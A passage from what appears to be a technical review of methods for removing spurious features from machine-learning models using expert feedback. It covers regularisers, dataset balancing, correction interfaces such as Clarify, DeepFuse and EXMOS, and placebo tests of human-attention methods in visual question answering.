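Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious feature. Randomising the backgrounds during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both features gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%. The harm to other groups was much smaller than on UrbanCars, probably because the pretrained network recognised the birds well.

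### Strong and weak spurious features in transformers

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in transformers. The researchers trained image models on data in which the background, a watermark or both matched the class. On test images where these links didn't hold, models trained with only the background link did worst, those with only the watermark link did best, and those with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak spurious feature, such as the watermark, may increase reliance on a stronger one. They didn't remove a feature from a model that already used both, so the evidence is indirect.

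MiMu is designed to reduce reliance on several unknown features at once. It first trains a model with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second model then learns to match the first one's predictions and attention, while random masking hides some positions so that the second model can't depend on a fixed region. On pictures with a misleading background and watermark, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.7%, and it almost didn't change on ordinary pictures.

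The results on text were less consistent. One task was to decide whether two questions with many words in common meant the same thing. BERT had tended to classify such pairs as duplicates because of the shared words. MiMu raised accuracy from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs with different meanings but lowered it from 85.2% to 69.8% on true duplicates, where the shared words had supported the correct classification.

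### Regularisers that suppress core features

Developers sometimes penalise large or numerous weights in the hope that a model will rely less on spurious features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested several of these penalties, called regularisers. In their set-up, an expert lists some concepts known to cause the outcome. The model's other inputs mix spurious features with core features that the expert didn't list.

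L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 (weight decay) penalises the sum of their squares. Hong and colleagues applied both penalties only to the unlisted inputs. A third regulariser, EYE (expert yielded estimates), encourages the model to use the expert's concepts and few others.

The L1, L2 and EYE penalties do not distinguish unlisted core features from spurious ones, so they can shift weight from the core features to a spurious one. Suppose the target is $u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unlisted core features, and a spurious feature $s$ happens to equal $u_1 + u_2$ in training. L1 puts a weight of 1 on $s$ rather than on each core feature, because the total is then 1 instead of 2. EYE does the same. L2 puts 2/3 on $s$ and 1/3 on each core feature.

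Hong and colleagues' experiments on artificial data are consistent with this. All the regularisers worked in a linear model when the spurious feature was related only to the expert's concepts. But L1, L2 and EYE increased reliance on the spurious feature when it was also related to unlisted core features. A fourth regulariser, which penalises each input according to its estimated causal effect, still worked. However, the researchers had supplied the estimate that the spurious feature had almost no effect, which is what a developer would need to find out.

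On sentence pairs from MultiNLI, regularisation strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made predictions worse, whereas moderate regularisation worked well on a version of MNIST where colour matched the label. An expert's list can therefore help only if it covers the core features that the spurious feature could replace. Even then, the regularisers were less effective in a neural network than in a linear model.

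### When balancing removes useful knowledge

An expert could avoid choosing which features to remove by balancing everything. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't work for text. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

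Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise pairs of words, and may then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this requires balancing the pairs too, and then longer combinations.

Balancing the pairs would also remove what the model should learn. In this training set, only the pairs show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". To balance them, a developer would have to add "not good" with a positive label. If every combination of words up to the length of the longest text were balanced, the model could not learn to predict labels from the text.

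Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader can assume so unless the text suggests otherwise. A model trained on data balanced to remove this correlation would have no sensible default. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models learn from richer context, and abstain or ask the user when the context isn't enough.

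This is a good argument against removing every correlation, but a weaker argument against removing a feature an expert has identified. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. The water behind a blurred bird might be a useful default if the model will be used where waterbirds are usually on water, but a hospital's metal token is not useful for diagnosing pneumonia at another hospital.

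### When removal is likely to help

Removal is most likely to help when the following conditions hold:

- **The link will change in use, or errors in small groups matter.** If the link will hold and only average accuracy matters, removal may have a cost and no benefit.
- **The core features are informative enough.** Alavi added four spurious features to small pictures of cats and dogs. An ordinary model scored 99.2% on similar pictures and 0% on its worst group. Removing all four links raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the 73% that the animals alone supported. No method of removal could have kept the original 99.2%.
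- **The training data show how the core features vary.** Where they don't, the developer should collect more examples or try self-training on unlabelled ones.
- **The remaining spurious features are weak.** It is safer to start with the strongest one, then test the others separately and together. Changing one feature at a time can miss a problem, because the others may keep the prediction the same. Measuring the change in the model's score is more sensitive.
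- **The removal leaves the core features intact.** In Alavi's Waterbirds test, 5% of bad edits, which swapped the bird but kept the old label, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was randomised. Someone should therefore check a sample of the edits before training on them.

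## Showing experts what their knowledge changed

A correction can fix the case on the screen and break others that the expert never sees, as the UrbanCars results showed. After a correction, an expert therefore needs to know:

- whether this prediction changed
- which other predictions changed
- whether accuracy rose or fell, overall and in each group
- whether the model now uses the intended feature

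No single display answers all four questions.

| Display | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instant re-prediction | The new answer for the case on the screen | Every other case |
| List of changed cases | Predictions that the correction fixed or broke | Right answers that still have a wrong reason |
| Accuracy by group | Who gained and who lost | Groups that nobody has labelled |
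| Paired attribution maps | Which regions mattered before and after | Size, tint and other features without a region |
| Paired counterfactual images | What it takes to change the prediction, before and after | Features that the image generator can't alter |

Suppose a correction to a skin-lesion classifier fixes its predictions on 30 of 1,000 test images but causes it to misclassify 20 others, 15 of which show malignant lesions. A dermatologist would probably reject the correction because of those 15 errors, but overall accuracy, which rises by one percentage point, doesn't show them.

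A display can help an expert decide about one case, understand the model, or improve it, but success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A doctor who sees an explanation may diagnose a patient better, even though the model hasn't changed. An expert can also raise a model's accuracy by trial and error without understanding why it rose.

### Editing attention and seeing a new prediction

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, tested whether instant re-prediction helps people decide. Their interface, CHM-Corr++, uses a bird classifier that finds the 50 training photographs most similar to a new one and compares them patch by patch. The screen has four parts:

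1. The photograph, under a grid of 7 by 7 patches. The user clicks on the patches that the classifier should compare.
2. Five training photographs of the predicted species, with the best-matching patches marked.
3. The prediction, which updates after each edit.
4. A choice between accepting and rejecting the classifier's original prediction.

In one example, the classifier used only patches on the bird's body and predicted "Summer Tanager". When the user added the beak, the prediction changed to the correct label, "Cardinal".

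Eighteen machine learning experts who were not bird experts made 1,400 decisions about photographs, half of which the classifier had originally got wrong. They were correct in 72.7% of decisions with a fixed explanation and 73.6% when they could edit the attention, a difference that was not statistically significant. The next table breaks down the decisions made with editing.

| Original prediction | After the user's edits | Correct decisions |
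|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Became wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed, but still wrong | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Became right | 65.4% |

A prediction that survived editing seems to have reassured people even when it was wrong. They rejected these wrong predictions only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the photographs differ between rows, so some of the variation in results may reflect how hard the birds were to identify.

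Nguyen and colleagues suggest that editing had little benefit because most of the birds were already large and centred, and because the classifier often failed whichever patches it used. Editing may help more with cluttered scenes. Nothing the users did retrained the classifier, so the study tested only decisions about single pictures.

### Learning from the model's response

Instant re-prediction can also teach people about the task. *Learning from AI* (Hattori, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes an app built around an attention branch network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The learner first judges a photograph. If the answer is wrong, the learner keeps repainting the attention map and watching the network's score until the network gives the correct label. The app then shows the network's own map for comparison.

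Thirty-six people with no medical knowledge studied for 30 minutes, in three groups of 12. The table gives their accuracy on 60 photographs.

| Study method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and correct labels only | 55.7% | 77.8% |
| App, with an uncorrected network | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| App, with a network trained on expert-edited maps | 53.5% | 79.4% |

The app with the expert-trained network beat plain labels by only one photograph in 60, which is too little to show that it teaches better. The uncorrected network was almost as accurate as the expert-trained one (94.4% compared with 97.2%), but its learners did about eight points worse than people who had no app. Some of them complained that the network's scores didn't change sensibly when they marked suspected disease. Instant feedback shows people what the network relies on, but a novice can't tell whether that is medically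 relevant.

### Clarify: describing the error in words

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) designed *Clarify* for people without machine-learning training. Users write a short description of what the model gets wrong. Their running example is a model that should separate squares from ovals but relies on colour.

The first screen, for reviewing errors, shows images from one class, with correctly classified ones on the left and misclassified ones on the right. All are squares, but those on the left are blue and those on the right are red.

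**Describing them.** The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", here with the word "red".

**Checking the description.** Clarify uses CLIP to measure how similar each validation image is to the phrase. It splits the images at a similarity threshold, so the user can see which ones match, and displays an Error Score. To compute the score, it treats a match as a guess that the model was wrong, and finds the threshold at which these guesses are most accurate:

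$$\text{Error Score} = 2\,(\text{Acc} - 0.5)$$

Here Acc is the average of the accuracies on misclassified and correctly classified images. If "red" matches 90% of the misclassified images and 20% of the correctly classified ones, Acc is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the score is 0.7. An uninformative phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The split images help to explain a low score. If many red squares are on the wrong side, CLIP has misread the phrase, and trying "crimson" instead might work better. If the split is correct, colour doesn't explain the errors.

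**Retraining.** The description then divides the training images of that class into those that match ($D_>$) and those that don't ($D_\le$). Clarify retrains the model's last layer to minimise the larger of the two losses, much as group DRO does:

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(D_>),\ \mathcal{L}(D_\le)\big)$$

Twenty-six people recruited online used Clarify on Waterbirds and CelebA, spending an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table compares the models retrained on their descriptions with other methods, all using the same CLIP network.

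| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

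On CelebA, a phrase such as "men" worked nearly as well as a group label for every image. On Waterbirds, participants raised worst-group accuracy by a mean of 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 12 points. Many users would want to reconsider such a correction, but the participants couldn't because the researchers retrained the models only after the study.

The researchers also scored each person by the description that produced the highest worst-group accuracy. A real user without group labels would have to choose by the Error Score instead, so the results in the table are somewhat optimistic.

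Lee and colleagues then used Clarify on ImageNet themselves and described 31 kinds of image that a model tended to misclassify. For example, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Clarify works only on errors that a person can describe in a few words and that CLIP can recognise. The researchers note that CLIP has limited coverage of medical images, so it might not match a radiologist's description of a faint artefact to the right scans.

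### DeepFuse: comparing the model before and after

DeepFuse does show users the retrained model. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, built it for engineers, who work through a series of tabs:

1. **Loading.** The user uploads a network, a set of images to inspect and a separate test set.
2. **Assessing attention.** An object detector lists what lies under the highlighted parts of the network's Grad-CAM maps. The user ticks the relevant objects, such as "person" for a classifier of men and women. Images with reasonable maps get a green border and the rest get a yellow one, which the user can overrule with a click.
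3. **Adjusting attention.** The current map appears on the left and a suggested outline on the right. The user accepts the outline or redraws it, and the system later fine-tunes the network on the results.
4. **Evaluation.** A dashboard compares the network before and after the correction. It sorts predictions into four types, according to whether the answer was right and whether the map was reasonable, and shows how each share changed. Other views give accuracy by object and the old and new maps for every image, side by side.

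The dashboard also includes a network fine-tuned without the user's outlines. This is valuable because a before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of the outlines from the effect of extra training.

Twelve developers tested DeepFuse on a gender classifier with a planted spurious feature, a green star in the corner of some pictures. All of them noticed the star's effect.

| Network | Accuracy | Overlap of map and person | Reasonable maps |
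|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuned without outlines | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with outlines (mean of 12) | 83.0% | 0.39 | 89.6% |

Fine-tuning without outlines produced about 31 of the 35 points gained in accuracy. The remaining four points are hard to interpret. In the training set, stars appeared only on pictures of men, but in both the inspected images and the test set they appeared only on pictures of women. If fine-tuning used the labels of the inspected images, a network could have scored well by learning that a star means a woman. Accuracy by group couldn't have revealed this, because the test set had no men with stars. The maps are more helpful and suggest that the outlines did shift attention towards the person.

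Fine-tuning took hours, so the developers came back the next day to see the results. Two of them wanted to see the effect of each adjustment immediately. One of the two also wanted figures on maps that had changed from reasonable to unreasonable, which is close to asking for a list of changed cases.

### A rhinocytology tool with editable explanations

*Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for doctors who examine cells from the nose. The system, Rhino-Cyt, finds the cells in a microscope image and sorts them into nine types. One panel shows the predicted type and lets the doctor choose another. A second panel shows a written justification that the doctor can edit.

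The doctor reviews the prediction and its justification and changes either or both. The system then logs the change and updates itself. An edit can directly change a simple model such as a decision tree, but for a neural network the system turns edits into additional training data.

The third step is called "Model Adaptation and Visualization of Impact", but the paper doesn't describe what the doctor would see. A doctor who relabels a cell will see the new label even if the model has learned nothing, so the display should keep the doctor's label separate from the model's new prediction and show what the model now predicts for similar cells. Esposito and colleagues had not yet tested the interface with users or measured its effect on accuracy, and they list better tracking of a correction's impact as future work.

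### Healthcare workers steering a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested which information helps experts improve a model. The system predicts diabetes from eight measurements, such as glucose and blood pressure, using the records of 768 women. Healthcare workers could drop a measurement, use sliders to exclude extreme values, or let the system correct problems in the data. After each change, the system retrained the model, updated the explanations, and showed the accuracy and how much it had changed. Editing tools often show accuracy. In a study for *Editable XAI* (2026), for example, 14 people edited rules with an accuracy indicator on screen.

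Seventy healthcare workers each used one of three dashboards for 15 minutes. One showed distributions, suspicious values and a quality rating for the training data. Another showed the model's main rules and the importance of each measurement. The third combined the two. With the combined dashboard, 89% of participants improved the model's accuracy, compared with 59% and 40% with the other two. The text gives the 59% for the data dashboard, but that figure fits only the model dashboard's group size, so the labels may be swapped.

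The combined dashboard demanded more effort, and the three groups didn't differ significantly in understanding or trust. This is evidence that a display can help people improve a model without improving their understanding of it. There are two reasons for caution:

- Participants could retrain repeatedly and keep the version with the highest test accuracy, so some of the improvement may be luck with that test set.
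- The researchers excluded 22 of the 92 people they recruited, mostly for unfinished work, it seems, and only 18 remained in the combined group. Those who coped with the busiest dashboard may have been unusually capable.

In interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, one said of a retrained model, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher." Six wanted the system to emphasise changes in the number of patients, since excluding unusual values also shrinks the training set. Four suggested that colleagues approve changes, and three wanted a history of changes with a way to undo them. None of the dashboards showed accuracy by group, so a user could have raised overall accuracy while lowering it for older patients, for example.

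### How giving feedback affects trust

Without measured results, people judge a correction by impression. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested such impressions with systems that never changed and whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Participants reviewed three rounds of predictions and estimated the accuracy after each round. Some only judged whether a prediction was right, while others also corrected the boxes around faces or the list of words behind a text's classification. Many believed that the system was learning from them.

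The effect sizes below are generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains.

| Task | People | Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces in images | 107 | Fell | 0.022 |
| Classifying texts, fixed order | 144 | Rose | 0.166 |
| Classifying texts, varied order | 94 | Rose | 0.045 |

In the face task, people who corrected boxes felt more strongly that the system had got worse than people who only marked answers right or wrong (effect size 0.037). The differences in trust and perceived accuracy were not statistically significant in this experiment, although the abstract states that giving feedback lowered both. The group's earlier study had found both effects. In the text tasks, the type of feedback made no significant difference.

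Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because a box that misses a face is plainly wrong, while people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most. But the tasks also differed in material and length, so this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, a display should report measured accuracy, because people thought systems had improved or declined when neither was true.

### How the order of cases affects corrections

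The order in which a system presents cases could distort people's corrections if early mistakes made them distrust the model. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in two experiments with 713 people in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where the model had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

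In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were correct. Depending on the group, the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout. Participants' own boxes covered 76%, 76% and 75% of the face on average, so the order hardly affected the quality of their corrections. The one small effect was that people who met most of the errors early relied slightly less on the model's box when it was wrong on a difficult image. Their own boxes overlapped it by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

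In the second experiment, 354 people checked two sets of 40, with a pretend update in between. In the first set, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second set was the same for everyone. On that set, all three groups covered 78% of the face on average, and their agreement with the model ranged from 61% to 63%. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly by order in either experiment.

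These results suggest that developers don't need to worry much about the order of the cases, though shuffling them is easy. But finding a face takes no expertise, and order may have more effect on a radiologist who works through ambiguous scans for an hour.

### A checklist for a usable display

"Used" means that people worked with the feature in a study, but the researchers didn't compare it with a version that lacked it.

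| A usable display should | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Show the new prediction for the edited case | Yes. It didn't significantly improve decisions in CHM-Corr++ |
| Keep the expert's label separate from the model's prediction | No |
| List the cases that the correction fixed and broke | No |
| Show overall accuracy before and after | Used in EXMOS and DeepFuse |
| Show accuracy for each group, with the number of cases | No |
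| Pair old and new attribution maps | Used by 12 developers in DeepFuse |
| Pair old and new counterfactual images | No. Researchers have compared such images themselves, as with the rat follicles |
| Include a model retrained without the expert's input | Used in DeepFuse |
| Show how well a description separates errors from correct cases | Used by 26 people in Clarify |
| Describe both the training data and the model | Yes. More healthcare workers improved the model with both |
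| Keep a history, allow undoing and support approval by colleagues | No. Some healthcare workers asked for these |
| Mix right and wrong cases | Yes. Order had only small effects on corrections |

A developer with limited time should start with the list of changed cases and accuracy by group. The list requires only the old and new predictions on a labelled test set, and accuracy by group also requires group labels. Both would reveal the kind of harm that overall accuracy does not show.

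## Testing whether the expert's knowledge caused the improvement

A corrected model can score higher for reasons unrelated to the expert's input. The best-documented example comes from visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture by choosing from a fixed list.

Models that answer questions about pictures often rely on the wording of the question instead of the picture. In one training set, "tennis" is the right answer to about 40% of questions that begin with "What sport", so a model can learn to say "tennis" whatever the picture shows. A test called VQA-CP (for "changing priors") penalises this by re-sorting an older dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

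### Two methods that use human attention

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps of the regions people need to answer a question. To make these maps, people started with a blurred picture and sharpened only the parts they needed. HINT trains a network to rank the objects in a picture in the same order as people do. The importance $\alpha_r$ of object $r$ is the sum of the gradients of the right answer's score with respect to the numbers that represent the object. The loss is

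$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal{S}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the pairs of objects that the network and people rank differently, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss. For the question "What colour are the bananas?", people would rank the bananas above the market stall. If the network gives the bananas an importance of 0.2 and the stall 0.5, this pair adds 0.3 to the loss. With maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%.

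Self-critical reasoning, which Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced, also uses the network's wrong answers. It starts from a set of objects that probably matter, and adds two terms to the loss:

- The first requires at least one object in the set to influence the right answer as much as any object outside it.
- The second takes the most influential object in the set, $v^*$, and up to five wrong answers that the network prefers to the right one. It penalises $\sum_a w(a)\,[S(a, v^*) - S(a_{\text{right}}, v^*)]$, where $S$ is an object's influence on an answer, measured by gradients, and $w(a)$ is smaller for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle".

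For example, a network may call a bathroom a bedroom because bedrooms are more common in the training data. The second term reduces the sink's influence on the answer "bedroom" relative to its influence on "bathroom".

Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.5% when the objects came from people's written explanations, and to 48.5% when they came from nouns in the question and answer, which required no extra human input. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the explanations.

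### Random cues worked as well as human ones

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with placebo feedback. To make irrelevant cues, they replaced each human importance score $s$ with $1 - s$, so the network learned to favour the regions people had ignored. To make random cues, they drew each score uniformly between 0 and 1.

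They also tried a penalty that uses no cues and pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The last two columns show the test results for yes-or-no questions and for questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Method | Cues | Training | Test | Test: yes/no | Test: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
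| No correction | – | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT | Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT | Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT | Random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| Self-critical reasoning | Human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| Self-critical reasoning | Irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Self-critical reasoning | Random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Penalty towards zero, on 1% of the data | None | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

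Overall test accuracy was almost the same with human, irrelevant and random cues, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Drawing new random cues on every pass through the data gave nearly the same results, so the cues didn't have to be consistent.

Human cues did change the network's explanations somewhat. Shrestha and colleagues checked how often the object that most influenced a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. With human cues, this was true for 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with self-critical reasoning. These shares are low, but higher than with the other cues.

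The "other" questions may be an exception to the overall result. On these, self-critical reasoning scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, while the penalty without cues scored 47.8%. The random cues may have restrained the network too much, because they also lowered its training accuracy more than the human cues did.

### Why forgetting helps on this test

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that all these methods worked as regularisation. The methods made the network fit the training data less closely, so it relied less on which answers were common there. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data, which explains why nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions.

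Suppose "no" is the right answer to 80% of one type of question in training but only 20% at test. Three strategies that ignore the picture would score as follows:

| Strategy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 80% | 20% |
| Guess evenly | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "yes" | 20% | 80% |

A model that just stops using the training frequencies gains 30 points at test, and one that reverses them gains 60. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) tried reversal on the real data by guessing at random, choosing each answer with probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. This scored 83% on the yes-or-no test questions, more than any published method they compared.

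On VQA v2, where answers have similar frequencies in the training and test sets, forgetting doesn't help. HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, and the penalty without cues lowered it to 62.6%.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that truly used the picture would do better on both the training and the test questions. This standard is too strict, because a model that stops relying on a spurious correlation should lose some accuracy on data that contain it, as the corrected classifier of posts about atheism did. The fact that irrelevant cues gave the same gain is much better evidence against the two methods.

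### Replies from later work

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) shows that human cues can help when a method makes fuller use of them. VisFIS trains a model to answer correctly from the important objects alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, to ignore changes in the unimportant ones, and to produce explanations that match the human cues. The table gives accuracy on test sets with changed answer frequencies. The third column shows a control that hides random objects during training and uses no human cues.

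| Dataset | No correction | Random objects hidden | HINT's ranking loss | VisFIS | VisFIS, random cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 36.8% | 39.1% | 38.0% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.8% | 31.7% | 32.0% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT (photographs, "other" questions) | 28.8% | 29.3% | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

With random cues, VisFIS did worse than no correction, so its gains depend on what the cues contain. But random cues are a harsh control, because they can train the model to be uncertain when the relevant object is visible. Comparing VisFIS with the better of the two versions without human cues is fairer, and VisFIS still scores 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points higher.

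Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier studies tested these methods under poor conditions. The models work from a detector's list of objects rather than the picture itself, so a method can't teach them to use an object the detector missed. On GQA, the detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions.

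Under the usual conditions, VisFIS raised accuracy on the changed test from 43.2% to 44.1%. Reich and Schultz then added the missing objects to the training data and counted only test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. Under these conditions, VisFIS raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, and HINT raised it to 64.2%. With less accurate cues, which often marked a neighbouring object as relevant, VisFIS reached only 66.4%, which suggests that the content of the cues mattered. The same changes brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, which has vaguer questions and sparser labels.

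*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), a second paper from the same group, questions the tests themselves. In a test with changed answer frequencies, one standard model answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers didn't depend properly on the relevant objects. Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by editing the core feature. If the right answer was "cat", they changed the cat in the object list to a dog or a bird and expected the answer to change too. The model scored 16.3% on this test, and 64.4% after training on data with the missing objects added. Its accuracy on the unedited questions was about 40% both times, so ordinary accuracy barely indicated whether the model used the picture.

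### Real and shuffled eye fixations

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used a better placebo than random numbers. It fine-tuned a vision transformer to match maps of where people look in photographs. The maps came from mouse movements, which approximate eye fixations. A control model received the same maps, each paired with the wrong photograph. This shuffling removes only the link between map and photograph, and keeps general properties such as people's tendency to look near the centre.

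The model trained on the real maps matched human attention better than the original model and the control on all five measures. It also switched from slightly favouring large objects to slightly favouring small ones, as people do, while the control showed no preference. The content of the fixations therefore affected where the model attended.

Human attention left the model's accuracy unchanged on ordinary photographs, distorted photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. On ordinary photographs, the results were 222 times more likely if the two models were equally accurate than if they differed. ObjectNet is the most relevant of these tests, because a model that had come to rely less on backgrounds should have improved there.

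The design also partly explains the equal accuracy. Knights updated only the self-attention weights, about a third of the total, and added a loss term that kept the final representation close to the original model's. A similar procedure on a ResNet-50 made its maps less like human ones and lowered its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%, so the "no cost" in the title applies only to the transformer.

### How a map can change without the model changing its mind

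Suppose a skin-lesion model has three inputs: $x_1$ for the lesion, $x_2$ for the part of a coloured patch inside the expert's mask, and $x_3$ for a part just outside it. Every patch covers both parts, so $x_2 = x_3$ in every picture. Compare two models:

$$f = x_1 + 3x_2 \qquad\qquad g = x_1 + 3x_3$$

The models $f$ and $g$ make the same predictions on every picture, but the gradient inside the mask is 3 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. An input-gradient penalty would therefore be lower for $g$, and an expert who looked only at the masked region would think the correction had worked. Removing the whole patch from a picture would show that $g$ relies on it as much as $f$ does.

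Attention maps have a different weakness, because the layers after the attention step don't have to use what that step selects. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by applying HINT's ranking loss to the network's attention weights instead of the gradients. The attention became more like people's, but accuracy on VQA-CP barely changed, from 39.5% to 39.4%. To find out why, they hid objects one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The rank correlation between an object's attention weight and its effect on the score was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

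Accuracy in this experiment fell by two points on yes-or-no questions and rose by two on "other" questions, so some individual answers changed. Training attention did raise accuracy in Reich and Schultz's improved conditions, from 62.5% to 66.2%.

Ying and colleagues found that a match between a model's explanation and human cues predicted a correct answer only when the explanation was also faithful, meaning that it reflected what the model used. When explanations were faithful, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time for the best matches and about 12% for the worst. The match made essentially no difference when explanations were unfaithful.

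### A test protocol

A developer can check a correction in six steps.

A placebo test retrains the model with the expert's cues shuffled between images, and tunes this version as carefully as the real one. A penalty that uses no cues is another useful control. The expert's contribution is the difference between the real and placebo versions. For HINT, that is only 0.1 points (48.2 − 48.1), although the corrected model gained 8.1 points over the uncorrected one. If the placebo does about as well as the real cues, as the arbitrary masks did in the six-method benchmark, the expert's knowledge didn't cause the gain. If the placebo makes the model worse, as the random teacher did, the corrected model must also beat the uncorrected one.

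An improvement can come only partly from the content of the explanations. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a language model to rate conversations, with or without written explanations of the ratings. Several kinds of random word sequence worked better than no explanation, but the real explanations worked best.

**2. Checking with a second explanation method** If an explanation method that played no part in the training still highlights the spurious feature, the correction may have changed only the first method's maps. Maps can give false alarms, so the next step is needed to settle the question.

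**3. Deleting and inserting pixels.** This test removes the tenth, quarter and half of the image that the explanation map highlights most, and records how far the model's confidence falls each time. It then shows the model only those pixels and records how much confidence remains. If confidence starts at 90%, falls to 30% without the highlighted quarter and is 85% with that quarter alone, the map is probably faithful. If confidence barely falls when the highlighted pixels are deleted, the map is poor evidence for the correction.

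A faithful map is not enough, as the similar test of CAMAL showed, so the evaluation should also add and remove the spurious feature itself. If this still changes many predictions, the correction has failed. The evaluation should fill any gaps left by removal in more than one way, since the filler itself may change the predictions.

**4. Group accuracy on data without the correlation.** The spurious feature should be unrelated to the label in the test data. If the correlation is reversed, as in VQA-CP, a model can score well by reversing its guesses. Researchers should also test the same trained model on ordinary data, and they should not use the final test set to choose its settings. The result counts against the correction if the groups that contradict the spurious correlation don't improve, or if other groups lose more accuracy than the expert would accept.

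Scores based on explanations can't replace this step. Across Ying and colleagues' models, accuracy on ordinary data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the changed test, and adding such scores didn't help predict the latter.

**5. Searching for new spurious features.** Researchers can repeat the original search on the corrected model, then edit any features it finds. They can also edit the core feature, as in the test that turned cats into dogs. The correction is incomplete if the model now depends on another irrelevant feature, or if its answer stays the same when the core feature changes.

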